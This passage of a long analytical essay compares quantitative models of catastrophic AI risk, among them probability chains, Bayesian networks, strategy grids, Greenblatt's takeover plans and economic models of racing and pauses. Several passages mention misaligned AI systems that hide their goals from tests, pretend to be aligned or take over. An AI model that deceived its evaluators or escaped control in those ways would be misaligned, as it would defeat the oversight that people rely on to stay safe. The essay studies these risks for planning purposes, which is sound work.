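1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

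Catastrophe happens only if all four safeguards fail, so the risk is the product of four probabilities, each the probability that one safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed.

The choice of breakdown matters most to people who know least. If they give every step a 50% chance, they get these results:

| How the argument is divided | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six premises must all hold for catastrophe | 1.6% |
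| Four safeguards must all fail | 6.3% |
| Three conditions must all hold for survival | 87.5% |

These breakdowns don't describe exactly the same outcome or period, but those differences can't explain such a wide range. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses the philosophers' four-safeguard model and warns about the limits of "linear" models of risk. He argues that someone with no reason to favour success or failure at each safeguard should assign a higher risk than they might first think, because of how the safeguards are related.

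An estimate of 50% that reflects ignorance therefore can't support a conclusion about the total. The breakdowns are more useful for checking arguments. Cappelen and colleagues ask people who reject the case for AI risk to say which route to survival they expect, since each route faces its own difficulty. A lasting ban, for example, needs the agreement of countries that would each gain by continuing the research. Someone who is 95% confident of survival has to believe there is a 95% chance that at least one of the four routes will work.

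### Averages over uncertain inputs

Carlsmith's headline figure also leaves out how unsure he is about each input. Bates claims in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that including this uncertainty lowers the best estimate to about 1.6%. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no alien civilisations.

Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that takes the invention of AGI for granted. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half the results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. A single very low answer makes the product small, and later answers can't raise it because no probability is greater than 1.

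That asymmetry is real, but it doesn't lower the expected risk. When a simulation draws the steps independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The survey's figures give 18.7% if one ignores uncertainty, and the ordinary average of the simulated results is near that. Bates gets 1.6% by using a geometric mean, which gives much more weight to very low values.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The ordinary mean is about 15%, and the geometric mean, calculated from the odds, is about 2%. Someone who has to act before finding out which is true should use 15%, because that is the probability of catastrophe given their evidence. A measure that halved the risk in both cases would have about a 7.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, not the 1% that the geometric mean implies. Readers of the essay similarly asked whether a geometric mean over possible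 worlds corresponds to any probability that people should act on. Some people do defend geometric means for combining forecasts from several people, but that is a different task.

The random mixing also separates answers that belong together. Nine of the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave a number for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's own numbers and averaging the nine results gives a risk of about 11%. Taking the number for each premise from a randomly chosen reviewer gives an average of only 5.6%. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were often pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers removes that pattern. Bates acknowledges that the method works badly when the inputs are correlated.

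The wide spread is still useful. The median of those nine results is 3.5%, a third of the mean, so most of the average comes from a few very worried reviewers. Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or high and prepare a strategy for each case. In the simulations, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power. The self-described experts in the survey put the chance of failure at roughly three in four, and the others put it at about even. Knowing which questions are most informative is a better guide to research than the 1.6% figure, but the simulated worlds are combinations of people's opinions, so research on containment will separate low-risk cases from high-risk ones only if those opinions reflect the real risks.

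### What the product tells someone choosing an action

Carlsmith says he does not address which interventions would reduce the risk, but his product of probabilities can still help a planner make a first comparison. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total if the others stay the same. A reduction of 10 percentage points therefore lowers the total more when applied to an unlikely premise than to a likely one. Lowering the third premise from 40% to 30% removes 1.3 percentage points of risk, while lowering the first from 65% to 55% removes 0.8.

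But the other probabilities may change too. Suppose that better testing lets developers find and fix the most obvious cases of misalignment, which lowers the probability of the third premise to 30%. The misaligned systems that the tests miss may be better at hiding their goals. If the fourth premise then rises from 65% to 75% and the fifth from 40% to 48%, the total is 5.3%, slightly higher than before. These increases are invented and the real ones may be smaller, so the example doesn't show that testing makes the world more dangerous. But a planner who changed only the third number would have credited the project with preventing a quarter of the risk.

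The 2070 deadline can also mislead. An action that delays APS systems until 2075 would make the first premise false and reduce the calculated risk to zero, even if the systems were just as dangerous when they arrived. Carlsmith notes that later end dates would raise his figures. Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so he thinks a delay would have benefits. But multiplying the six probabilities can't separate those benefits from the effect of the deadline. To compare two plans, a strategist would need to estimate all six probabilities under each plan, using a later end date.

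Governments face a further difficulty because they have to justify burdensome policies to people who reject the estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which would require companies and individuals who benefit from open models to give something up because of a speculative risk. It argues that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. On this view, a foundation could use Carlsmith's calculation to decide how to spend its own money, but a legislature could not use it to justify such limits.

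### MTAIR's network of the debate

The MTAIR project tried to address some of the problems with a single chain. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of online posts, its members set out to map the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic risk from AI and the relationships between them. They built on an earlier diagram of the debate's key questions by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. They also wanted to turn the map into software that could use probabilities to help people explore the issues, plan or make decisions.

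The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), arranges the map roughly in the order in which events would unfold. A reader can follow one path through it:

1. General beliefs about AI, including analogies with other things, affect what people expect at every later stage.
2. Some combination of technologies leads to high-level machine intelligence.
3. Its capabilities then grow steadily, jump suddenly, or accelerate as AI improves itself.
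4. Training may produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, which can differ from the one its developers trained it for. Researchers call such a system a mesa-optimiser.
5. Safety research may or may not prevent this or make the system safe in some other way.
6. If it doesn't, people may lose control or AI may take over.

The advantage over a chain is that one cause can affect several later events. In an invented example, AI capabilities have a 30% chance of jumping suddenly. After a jump, there is a 50% chance that developers deploy a misaligned system, and if they do, an 80% chance that they can't regain control. With steady growth, the two probabilities are 20% and 30%. The total risk is

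0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 16.2%

Averaged over both kinds of growth, the chance of misaligned deployment is 29% and the chance of failing to regain control is 45%. Multiplying these averages gives 13%, which is too low because it ignores that a sudden jump makes both more likely. Soares fears people will make this mistake in a chain. In a network, the modeller has to estimate the effect of the common cause explicitly.

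A planner can also use a network to calculate how an action would change the risk. If alignment research halves the chance of misaligned deployment when growth is steady, but finishes too late to help after a jump, the risk falls by 2.1 percentage points. If better emergency controls cut the chance of failing to regain control from 80% to 70% after a jump and from 30% to 10% otherwise, the risk falls by 4.3 points. The controls look better in this example because they also help after a jump. A real comparison would require estimates of these effects.

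MTAIR needed experts to supply conditional probabilities. The MTAIR team described the model as preliminary and asked readers for feedback, partly as a form of expert elicitation. Comments can show that a question is missing or that two hypotheses are wrongly connected, but collecting a full set of probabilities is a different task. It grows quickly, since a yes-or-no question with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities.

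The abstract of the 2022 report describes a first version of the software that can incorporate probabilities and support decisions. The abstract gives no elicited probabilities, total risk or ranking of policies. Bates, writing when the project was still expected to publish more, hoped the project would replace the survey's numbers with definitive ones. In 2022 the project reported a map of the disagreements and a tool for calculating with them. A strategist can use the map to check whether a plan accounts for an important dispute, such as whether capabilities will jump, but not to tell whether one plan is better than another.

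### Building the networks automatically

Drawing such a network by hand takes a long time. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do it. The system produces a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which others and every event has a probability for each combination of its causes. From the arrows and probabilities, a computer can calculate how likely any outcome is.

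AMTAIR works in two stages. A language model first extracts the claims in a written argument and the causal relationships between them, in a structured text format. The system then extracts probabilities and adds them to the structure. Separating the stages should make mistakes easier to find, since a person can check the causal relationships before looking at any probabilities.

Meyer demonstrated the system on Carlsmith's argument, among other examples, and reports that it reduced weeks of manual work to minutes. This shows that a language model can translate a complex written argument into a working network. Carlsmith's argument was a favourable test, though, because he had already numbered his premises and given each a probability. Many arguments about AI risk have no numbered premises or probabilities, so a language model would have to guess what the writer meant. Meyer describes the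 extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

If the method becomes reliable, it could make people's views much easier to compare. A researcher could convert essays by Soares and Carlsmith into networks and see which differences in their assumptions account for most of the difference between 77% and 5%. Meyer also wants to use the networks to evaluate policies and to link them to prediction markets, so that the estimates change as people trade on new information. The markets would keep only some inputs current, because they can help only with questions that someone will eventually be able to settle.

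Evaluating policies is harder. Carlsmith left interventions out of his report, so even a perfect translation of it would not show how a policy changes the probabilities.

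## Which strategy suits which combination of circumstances?

Unlike Carlsmith's calculation, two models that are simple enough to use without a computer compare interventions directly. In 2024 Sammy Martin, who devised the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, worked with Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke to compare three strategies on a grid of timelines against how hard alignment is. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt described five plans for reducing the risk of AI takeover and sorted them by how much political will each needs.

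### Three strategies

The grid compares broad plans that people working on AI governance could urge on governments and AI companies:

1. Cooperative development: national laws and international agreements favour trustworthy developers, who use their lead to build protective technology, such as stronger cyberdefences, before dangerous AI spreads. No single project dominates.
2. Strategic advantage: the United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its AI companies in law or in practice and races to build aligned AI first. The winning project then keeps dangerous AI out of other hands.
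3. Global moratorium: countries jointly slow or stop AI development above some level of capability until safety research has caught up. They do so by controlling large training runs and the sale of advanced chips.

Martin and his colleagues judge outcomes by ranked priorities. The first is to avoid extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing, the second is to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and the third is to keep society free to improve its values. This ranking makes the grid a decision model, but it doesn't show how much extra risk of permanent dictatorship would be acceptable in return for a lower risk of extinction. A planner choosing between a race and a moratorium may have to make that trade.

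### Reading the grid

Timelines on the grid end when AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. In simplified form, these are the preferred strategies:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is about three years away or less | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
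| Moderate (levels 4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strong oversight, or strategic advantage around levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
| Hard (levels 8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly under ten years | Cooperative development |

If AI is four years away and alignment is easy, the preferred strategy in the grid is a race. Today's methods would make AI do what its builders want, so the main dangers are that criminals misuse it or that a hostile state gets it first. Four years is probably too short for regulators to act and for society to adopt new defences, whereas a single government project could keep the most dangerous systems out of circulation.

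If AI is still four years away but alignment is hard, the preferred strategy is a moratorium. Any system that anyone builds would develop dangerous goals, so it no longer matters who wins, and the competition becomes what the paper calls a "suicide race". Changing only the difficulty of alignment changes the advice from speeding up to stopping. A government that raced because it believed alignment was at level 2, when it was at level 9, would make the catastrophe happen sooner.

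Changing only the arrival date can also change which strategy is best. If alignment is hard but AI is 25 years away, the grid favours cooperative development, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI and countries might learn to work together. Campaigners who push for a moratorium now could use up their political influence long before they need it.

In the easy row, the preferred strategy changes from cooperation to a race as arrival gets closer, and then to a moratorium. With only two or three years left, society could not adapt even to AI that reliably obeys its owners, so almost everyone would benefit from a delay. Short timelines therefore do not always favour racing. A planner who expects AI in four years and one who expects it in two may want opposite policies.

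The paper describes moderate alignment difficulty, around levels 5 and 6, as the least explored part of the grid. Systems at these levels may pretend to be aligned, and ordinary product regulation is badly suited to detecting this. If AI is ten years away, governments may have time to design better oversight. But a single national project could put as much alignment research into its systems as it wanted, without having to enforce standards on competing companies. The case for strategic advantage therefore extends to longer timelines at these levels than it does when alignment is easy.

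### Starting from indifference

Martin and his colleagues assume that the planner is roughly indifferent between the strategies before considering timelines and difficulty. They admit this is unrealistic but do it to isolate the effect of those two parameters. The grid therefore shows how much each combination should move a planner towards or away from a strategy. The planner still has to combine that shift with their own starting preference.

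Suppose a planner rates strategic advantage ten points below cooperative development because pursuing strategic advantage could start a war. If short timelines and easy alignment (the grid's top-left cell) together add six points to strategic advantage's score, the planner should still choose cooperation, which leads by four points.

The paper itself argues that cooperative development has the fewest inherent risks and should be the default if it can work. Strategic advantage concentrates power in one project, which could become corrupt or build a misaligned system with no alternative to fall back on. Adding these views to the grid would enlarge the area where cooperation is preferred.

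Other strategists start from different preferences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares four scenarios: an internationally agreed halt, a US national project, a lightly regulated world much like today's, and a world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. It concludes that all but the halt carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Someone who agrees would need very strong evidence that alignment is easy before supporting a race.

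The grid also includes only a few strategies. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out nine, so the best strategy in a given cell may be one that the grid leaves out. IAPS also hopes to help people find policy objectives that make sense under several visions. Better tests for dangerous capabilities may be one such objective. Under cooperative development, regulators need such tests to enforce standards, and supporters of a moratorium need them to convince governments that the danger is real.

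### What if a strategy fails?

The grid treats all three strategies as possible, although its authors think a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about and cooperative development the easiest. Their comparison assumes that China might negotiate in good faith, that strong evidence of danger could persuade countries to slow down, and that regulators can write rules that actually require safety testing. If any of these assumptions is false, some cells are wrong. For example, a race may be better than cooperation even on long timelines if no rival will keep an agreement.

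Failure matters most for a moratorium, because a partial one could be worse than none. The most careful developers would probably stop while the least careful continued, so the careful ones would lose the lead they need to build defences.

Readers of the comparison disagreed about whether a moratorium could hold. One argued that stopping large training runs would delay dangerous AI only briefly, because researchers would turn to more efficient methods until personal computers were enough to build it. Another expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence, built by a multibillion-dollar project, and one that runs on a few consumer chips, and thought governments could control chips much as they control pseudoephedrine, a medicine used to make methamphetamine. The first replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, which is tolerable for a drug but not for something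 that could help one person kill most of humanity.

Both arguments can be partly right, because they concern different dangers. Limits on large training runs could delay superintelligence for years while doing little to stop people from using smaller models to make biological weapons. The grid puts all these dangers in one column, so a planner has to decide separately which ones the moratorium is meant to prevent.

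### Takeoff speed as a shadow of timelines

The grid has no axis for takeoff speed because later arrival is expected to mean slower takeoff. If the distance from today's AI to the final level is fixed, the reasoning goes, taking longer to cover it means rising more gradually. This is true of the average pace, but progress could be slow for 18 years and then cover the remaining distance in two.

The AI Futures Model partly supports the assumption that a late takeoff would be gradual, but Davidson's model and Kokotajlo's own doubts both allow for one that is late and fast. This question matters most for the cells on the right of the grid. Cooperative development works best when takeoff is gradual, because companies and governments need time to spread defences and no country can suddenly leap ahead. If takeoff is late but fast, they would have 20 years to prepare, but cooperation might then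 have to work within months.

A fast takeoff makes a moratorium more desirable but leaves less time to negotiate one. A moratorium is most practical if countries agree on it before takeoff, or agree in advance on a trigger, such as AI that can replace human scientists.

The paper also ties the balance between attack and defence to alignment difficulty, since people can't build reliable defences from unreliable AI. Yet easily aligned AI could still favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one obedient system while defenders have to protect everyone. The paper acknowledges this danger in its case for a moratorium if timelines are very short, but its grid doesn't let a planner vary the balance separately from alignment difficulty.

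### Averaging over the cells

Each cell shows what to do if the planner knows the arrival date and the difficulty, but nobody knows these. A planner with timelines as broad as Ord's can't even choose a single column.

One reader objected that a moratorium is better even if alignment has only a modest chance of being hard, because misaligned AI could do far more damage than a delay. The reader allowed an exception if a moratorium might permanently prevent good AI. The reader also thought that racing requires confidence in several other things, including that one's own side will win and that its victory would be better than a rival's.

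One of the authors replied that each cell in the grid assumes certainty, and agreed that a full probability distribution would probably favour a moratorium more heavily than the grid suggests. But the author added that an attempted moratorium can end in the same catastrophe if careful developers give up their lead and someone else builds misaligned AI. The author thought American control would be better than Chinese control, but not by nearly enough to justify a race, and considered the choice between one central project and the spread of dangerous AI to many people more important.

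An invented example with short timelines shows how the objection and the reply fit together. These are the shares of the future's value that each choice would lose:

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 90% |
| Moratorium that holds | 20% | 30% |
| Moratorium that fails | 40% | 95% |

If the moratorium is certain to hold, it is better than a race whenever the chance that alignment is hard is above about 14%. A planner who is 80% confident that alignment is easy should therefore choose the moratorium, even though a race is better in the most likely case. On average, a race would lose 26% of the future's value (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90), and the moratorium would lose 22%.

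Allowing for failure changes the result:

| Chance that alignment is hard | Average loss from a race | Average loss if the moratorium holds | Average loss if it fails | Chance of holding that makes it worth attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 67.5% | 41% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 95% | 8% |

If there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, the moratorium is worth attempting only if it is very likely to hold. At 50%, it is worth attempting even if it will probably fail. The disagreement is therefore about how likely alignment is to be hard and how likely the moratorium is to hold, and the grid contains neither probability. People who agree about one of them can still reach opposite conclusions about the moratorium.

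Uncertainty also somewhat favours strategies that are easy to leave. Countries that start with cooperative development can gradually tighten their rules into a moratorium, or switch to a national project. A race is much harder to leave because rivals will have started racing too. Countries could move from a moratorium to cooperation, but if chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance very suddenly once the limits were lifted. The authors therefore lean towards cooperation when the evidence is unclear. This flexibility helps little if evidence about alignment difficulty arrives too late for anyone to change course, which is most likely on short timelines.

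### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how hard people in power are willing to try. More political will buys more time for safety work when AI becomes dangerous:

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
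| C | The leading AI company, using its lead over competitors | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Under Plan A, countries invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow. Under Plan C, the company hurries to build AI systems it can trust to take over the safety work, and may have to hand it over before its methods are fully reliable. Under Plan D, the team tries to get as much useful safety research as it can from AI and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Conditions when Greenblatt was writing roughly matched Plan D, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

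He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. The overall risk is the average of the five plans' risks, weighted by how likely each plan is.

Plans B and C should have risks between 7% and 45%, since they need less political will than Plan A and more than Plan D. If all five plans are equally likely, the overall risk is then between 28% and 43%. If Plan D has a 60% chance and Plan E a 20% chance, the overall risk is between 43% and 51%, however the remaining 20% is divided among the other three. The plan probabilities are invented, but they show that the overall risk depends mainly on the chance of ending up with Plan D or E.

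### Why Plans C and D?

Greenblatt concludes from his estimates of each plan's probability and risk that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D. Part of the reason is that safety work can reduce risk more under Plan D than under Plan A. If Plan A happens, further work can lower the risk by at most 7 percentage points. Under Plan D, cutting the risk by just a sixth, from 45% to 37.5%, would lower it by 7.5 points. If, hypothetically, Plan D had a 40% chance and Plan A a 10% chance, that work on Plan D would lower overall risk by 3 points, compared with at most 0.7 for work that matters only under Plan A.

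Although Plan E has the highest risk, the main task there is to increase political will, because hardly anyone would use the results of safety research. Under Plans C and D, safety researchers would have somebody to work with, and both plans depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

The foundation's two-year project fits these plans well. A company with a lead of a few months has no time to develop safety techniques from scratch, so it needs detailed, ready-to-use instructions. The US–China deal that Kokotajlo calls Plan A would delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even that would not leave quite enough time to finish the fifteen-year project.

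Increasing political will could lower the overall risk about as much as improving the plans. Moving five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 1.9 points, and moving five from Plan E to Plan D would lower it by 1.5. If Plan D has a 40% chance, reducing its risk from 45% to 40% would lower the overall risk by 2 points. The best use of money depends on which of these changes is easiest to make, and the risk estimates don't measure that.

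Some people argue that political will is the main thing missing. They say that most good safety practices are basic ideas researchers have known from the start, and that competition keeps companies from adopting them, so governments have to enforce them. Others complain that safety researchers already spend too much time on scenarios in which companies accept expensive and inconvenient measures. In their view, company staff avoid saying how little delay their employers would tolerate because it would make them look reckless, and outsiders avoid discussing less burdensome measures for fear of lowering expectations. If so, less burdensome measures that would work under Plan D may be unusually neglected.

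A successful campaign also might not reduce the risk from 45% to 7%. Countries might agree to Plan A because an alarming accident had shown that alignment was hard, in which case they would face a worse problem than if a campaign had persuaded them. Or they might agree because AI was arriving slowly, and the slower pace would account for part of the lower risk. A planner needs to know how the risk would change if political will rose and everything else stayed the same.

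### What each model leaves out

Martin and his colleagues treat an international agreement as something to choose, whereas Greenblatt mostly treats the amount of political will as a circumstance to prepare for. A government can therefore use the grid to decide what to aim for, while a company's safety team, which can't arrange a treaty, can use the plans to decide what to do without one.

Greenblatt's table gives risks that can be used directly in a calculation, but they depend on unstated assumptions about timelines and alignment difficulty. For example, the value of a six-month lead depends on how much AI can speed up safety research. With a tenfold speedup, a company could use those six months to do work that would otherwise take five years. That would be more than enough if alignment needed two more years of work at the old pace, but far too little if it needed twenty.

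Two people could also agree on the 45% figure for Plan D and still have good reason to support different projects. Suppose both think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. One puts the risk at 45% in either case. The other puts it at 10% if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard, which also averages 45%. A project that halves the risk when alignment is easy, but does nothing when it is hard, would lower the overall risk by about 11 percentage points on the first person's estimates and 2.5 on the second's.

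A planner could combine the two models by estimating the takeover risk for each of the five plans in each of the nine cells, which would require 45 estimates. The planner would also need the probability of each cell and the probability of each plan within it. The plan probabilities could differ between cells because visible signs that alignment is hard might make governments more willing to act.

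## Can a model work out how fast AI should be developed?

The grid of strategies and Greenblatt's plans treat the pace of development as a choice between a few broad cases, such as a race or a moratorium. Other researchers treat it as a quantity that a model can optimise. These researchers all start from the same trade-off. Delay gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, but it also lengthens the period in which something else can go wrong.

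The result depends on how the danger builds up. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger, state and step, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In models of AI development, state hazard is the danger per month of having AI of a given capability, so the total danger grows with the time spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, such as the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. If people learn nothing about safety in the meantime, going from one level to another brings the same total step hazard whether it takes one year or five, so slower progress only adds state hazard. Safety knowledge gained along the way can reduce both kinds.

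Hazards add up over time. If the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

### AI against the other dangers

McAleese (2022) asks in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* which arrival date for superintelligence would give humanity the best chance of survival. He treats the danger from AI as a single event that happens when somebody builds the first superintelligence. If that superintelligence is aligned, it then protects humanity from most other dangers. Delaying it makes the event safer but leaves humanity exposed to those other dangers for longer.

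McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He uses Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar state risks, which together add about 0.003 points a year. A year of research therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds.

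New technologies other than AI are a bigger worry. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other risks from future technology total about 8% this century, compared with 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that if these risks are higher than the risk from AI, or are growing, it may be safer to build superintelligence sooner. But whether to wait another year depends on how much each risk changes in that year. Spread evenly, 8% a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, much less than the full point that a year of research removes.

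This result could change if the danger is not spread evenly over time, because a delay that runs past the invention of some very dangerous technology could take on most of the risk at once. McAleese's estimate of one point a year may also be too high. He considers it good enough if it is within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for the 300-fold comparison, but if research removes only a tenth of a point a year, the gain and the loss are about equal.

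McAleese would rather avoid the trade-off by slowing all dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he doubts that countries could easily coordinate this. His calculation also leaves out the danger from AI systems that already exist during a delay, such as the very capable system a company would still have if it paused just short of superintelligence.

### Three equations for a takeoff

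The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models that danger explicitly. His measure of capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The first equation describes how quickly capability grows:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

*K* is a company's computing power, which doubles every six months whatever the company does, and *x* is the share of it used for capability research. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. φ(*F*) represents AI's help with research and rises tenfold over the takeoff.

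The second equation describes the growth of safety knowledge, *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = σ × *y*(*s*)

Here *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual share of 5%. The multiplier *y* is 1 at that share and rises with diminishing returns, so a company that put all its computing power into safety research would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

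The third equation gives the hazard:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, and it keeps protecting people from later, stronger systems. With σ at 0.086, a year of research at the usual share cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

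At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three months to cover the rest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability growth, which means in those last three months. The total hazard is 1.39, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

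### When a pause lowers the risk

A companion paper applies the same equations to pauses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, first supposes that a company pauses briefly and then resumes exactly where it stopped, at the same pace. The hazard saved by each month of pause is

knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − current state hazard

At the start of the takeoff, the benefit of a pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, because nearly all the danger is still ahead and the company's existing system adds very little. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds and becomes negative at about month 16. By then the company would be waiting with a dangerous system, and there would be little remaining hazard for new knowledge to reduce. A pause is useful for slightly longer if the company moves its research computing to safety, and for about a month less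 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

Growing computing power complicates this result. A company that resumes after a pause has more chips than before, so it spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This assumes that a unit of progress is equally dangerous at any speed. If sudden jumps are much more dangerous, the burst of progress after a pause could raise the risk instead.

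A steady slowdown doesn't have this advantage. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches the takeoff to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk by 5.4 points.

Gan's formula favours early pauses, but later ones can be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies to the final systems, the best 12-month pause begins at about month nine. It leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Either condition alone makes little difference.

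### Why competing companies go faster

In the paper on racing, three companies each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When one company speeds up, it endangers all three but considers only its own loss. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of what the companies could gain in total. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

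Gan calculates how much hazard an extra month must save before it is worth accepting. He calls this the hurdle:

hurdle under a common rule = *r*
hurdle for competing companies = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Suppose there are three companies (*N* = 3), the monthly discount rate is 0.25% (*r* = 0.0025), the effect of a month's lead on the odds is 0.075 (κ = 0.075), and the prize is half of the total value (π = 0.5). Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the total hazard by at least 0.0025. A competing company would delay only for a cut of at least about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the prize, which doesn't affect the common rule because one of the companies wins it at any speed.

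These are the main results:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same companies if arriving first brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

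The best common rule is close to a halt. It has to be, because growth in computing power soon makes up for a smaller share. With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff in months, *T*, follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / *x*)

Halving the research share delays completion by only about four months. To delay completion to 69 months, companies must cut the share by a factor of about 800. During that time their computing power grows about 2,900-fold, so by the end even 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing company devotes to research at the start. Gan acknowledges that the rule does not affect the growth of computing power. Companies seem unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years while their products barely improve.

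The common rule maximises the companies' joint expected value and leaves out benefits to customers and losses to everybody else, so it is also not the best policy for society. The 69-month figure therefore shows how slowly the companies would go if they could bind one another. A government might want to go slower if it also counted the lives at stake, or faster if it gave great weight to new medicines.

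One company slowing down alone achieves much less. If it cuts research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Racing also offsets some of the benefit of better safety work. When every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk is still 54%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, releases come late and leave things out, and they also help foreign rivals.

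### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where they are judgements, so they are not predictions of the model. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and he set the importance of arriving first to produce that share. The model's own results are the figures for other rules.

The productivity of safety research, σ, has a similar origin. In the same example, the AI Futures Project judges that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause during which computing power does not grow, and sets σ so that the pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The case for slowing down depends on that value. If σ were zero, a steady slowdown would only increase the risk, and a common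 rule would not slow development.

Gan notes that Greenblatt also gives a 75% risk, but that figure is for Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to make AI safe. Companies that devote 5% of their computing power to safety may be closer to Plan D, for which Greenblatt gives about 45%.

Gan tests several changes to the inputs. The 48 months in the table follows from the formula for the length of the takeoff:

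| | Original scenario | 25% risk when racing | 36-month takeoff when racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff under the best common rule | 69 months | about 48 months | 84 months |
| Risk under the best common rule | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Reduction in risk from the rule | 69 points | 21 points | 71 points |
| Share of that reduction due to removing the prize for speed | 65% | 44% | 69% |

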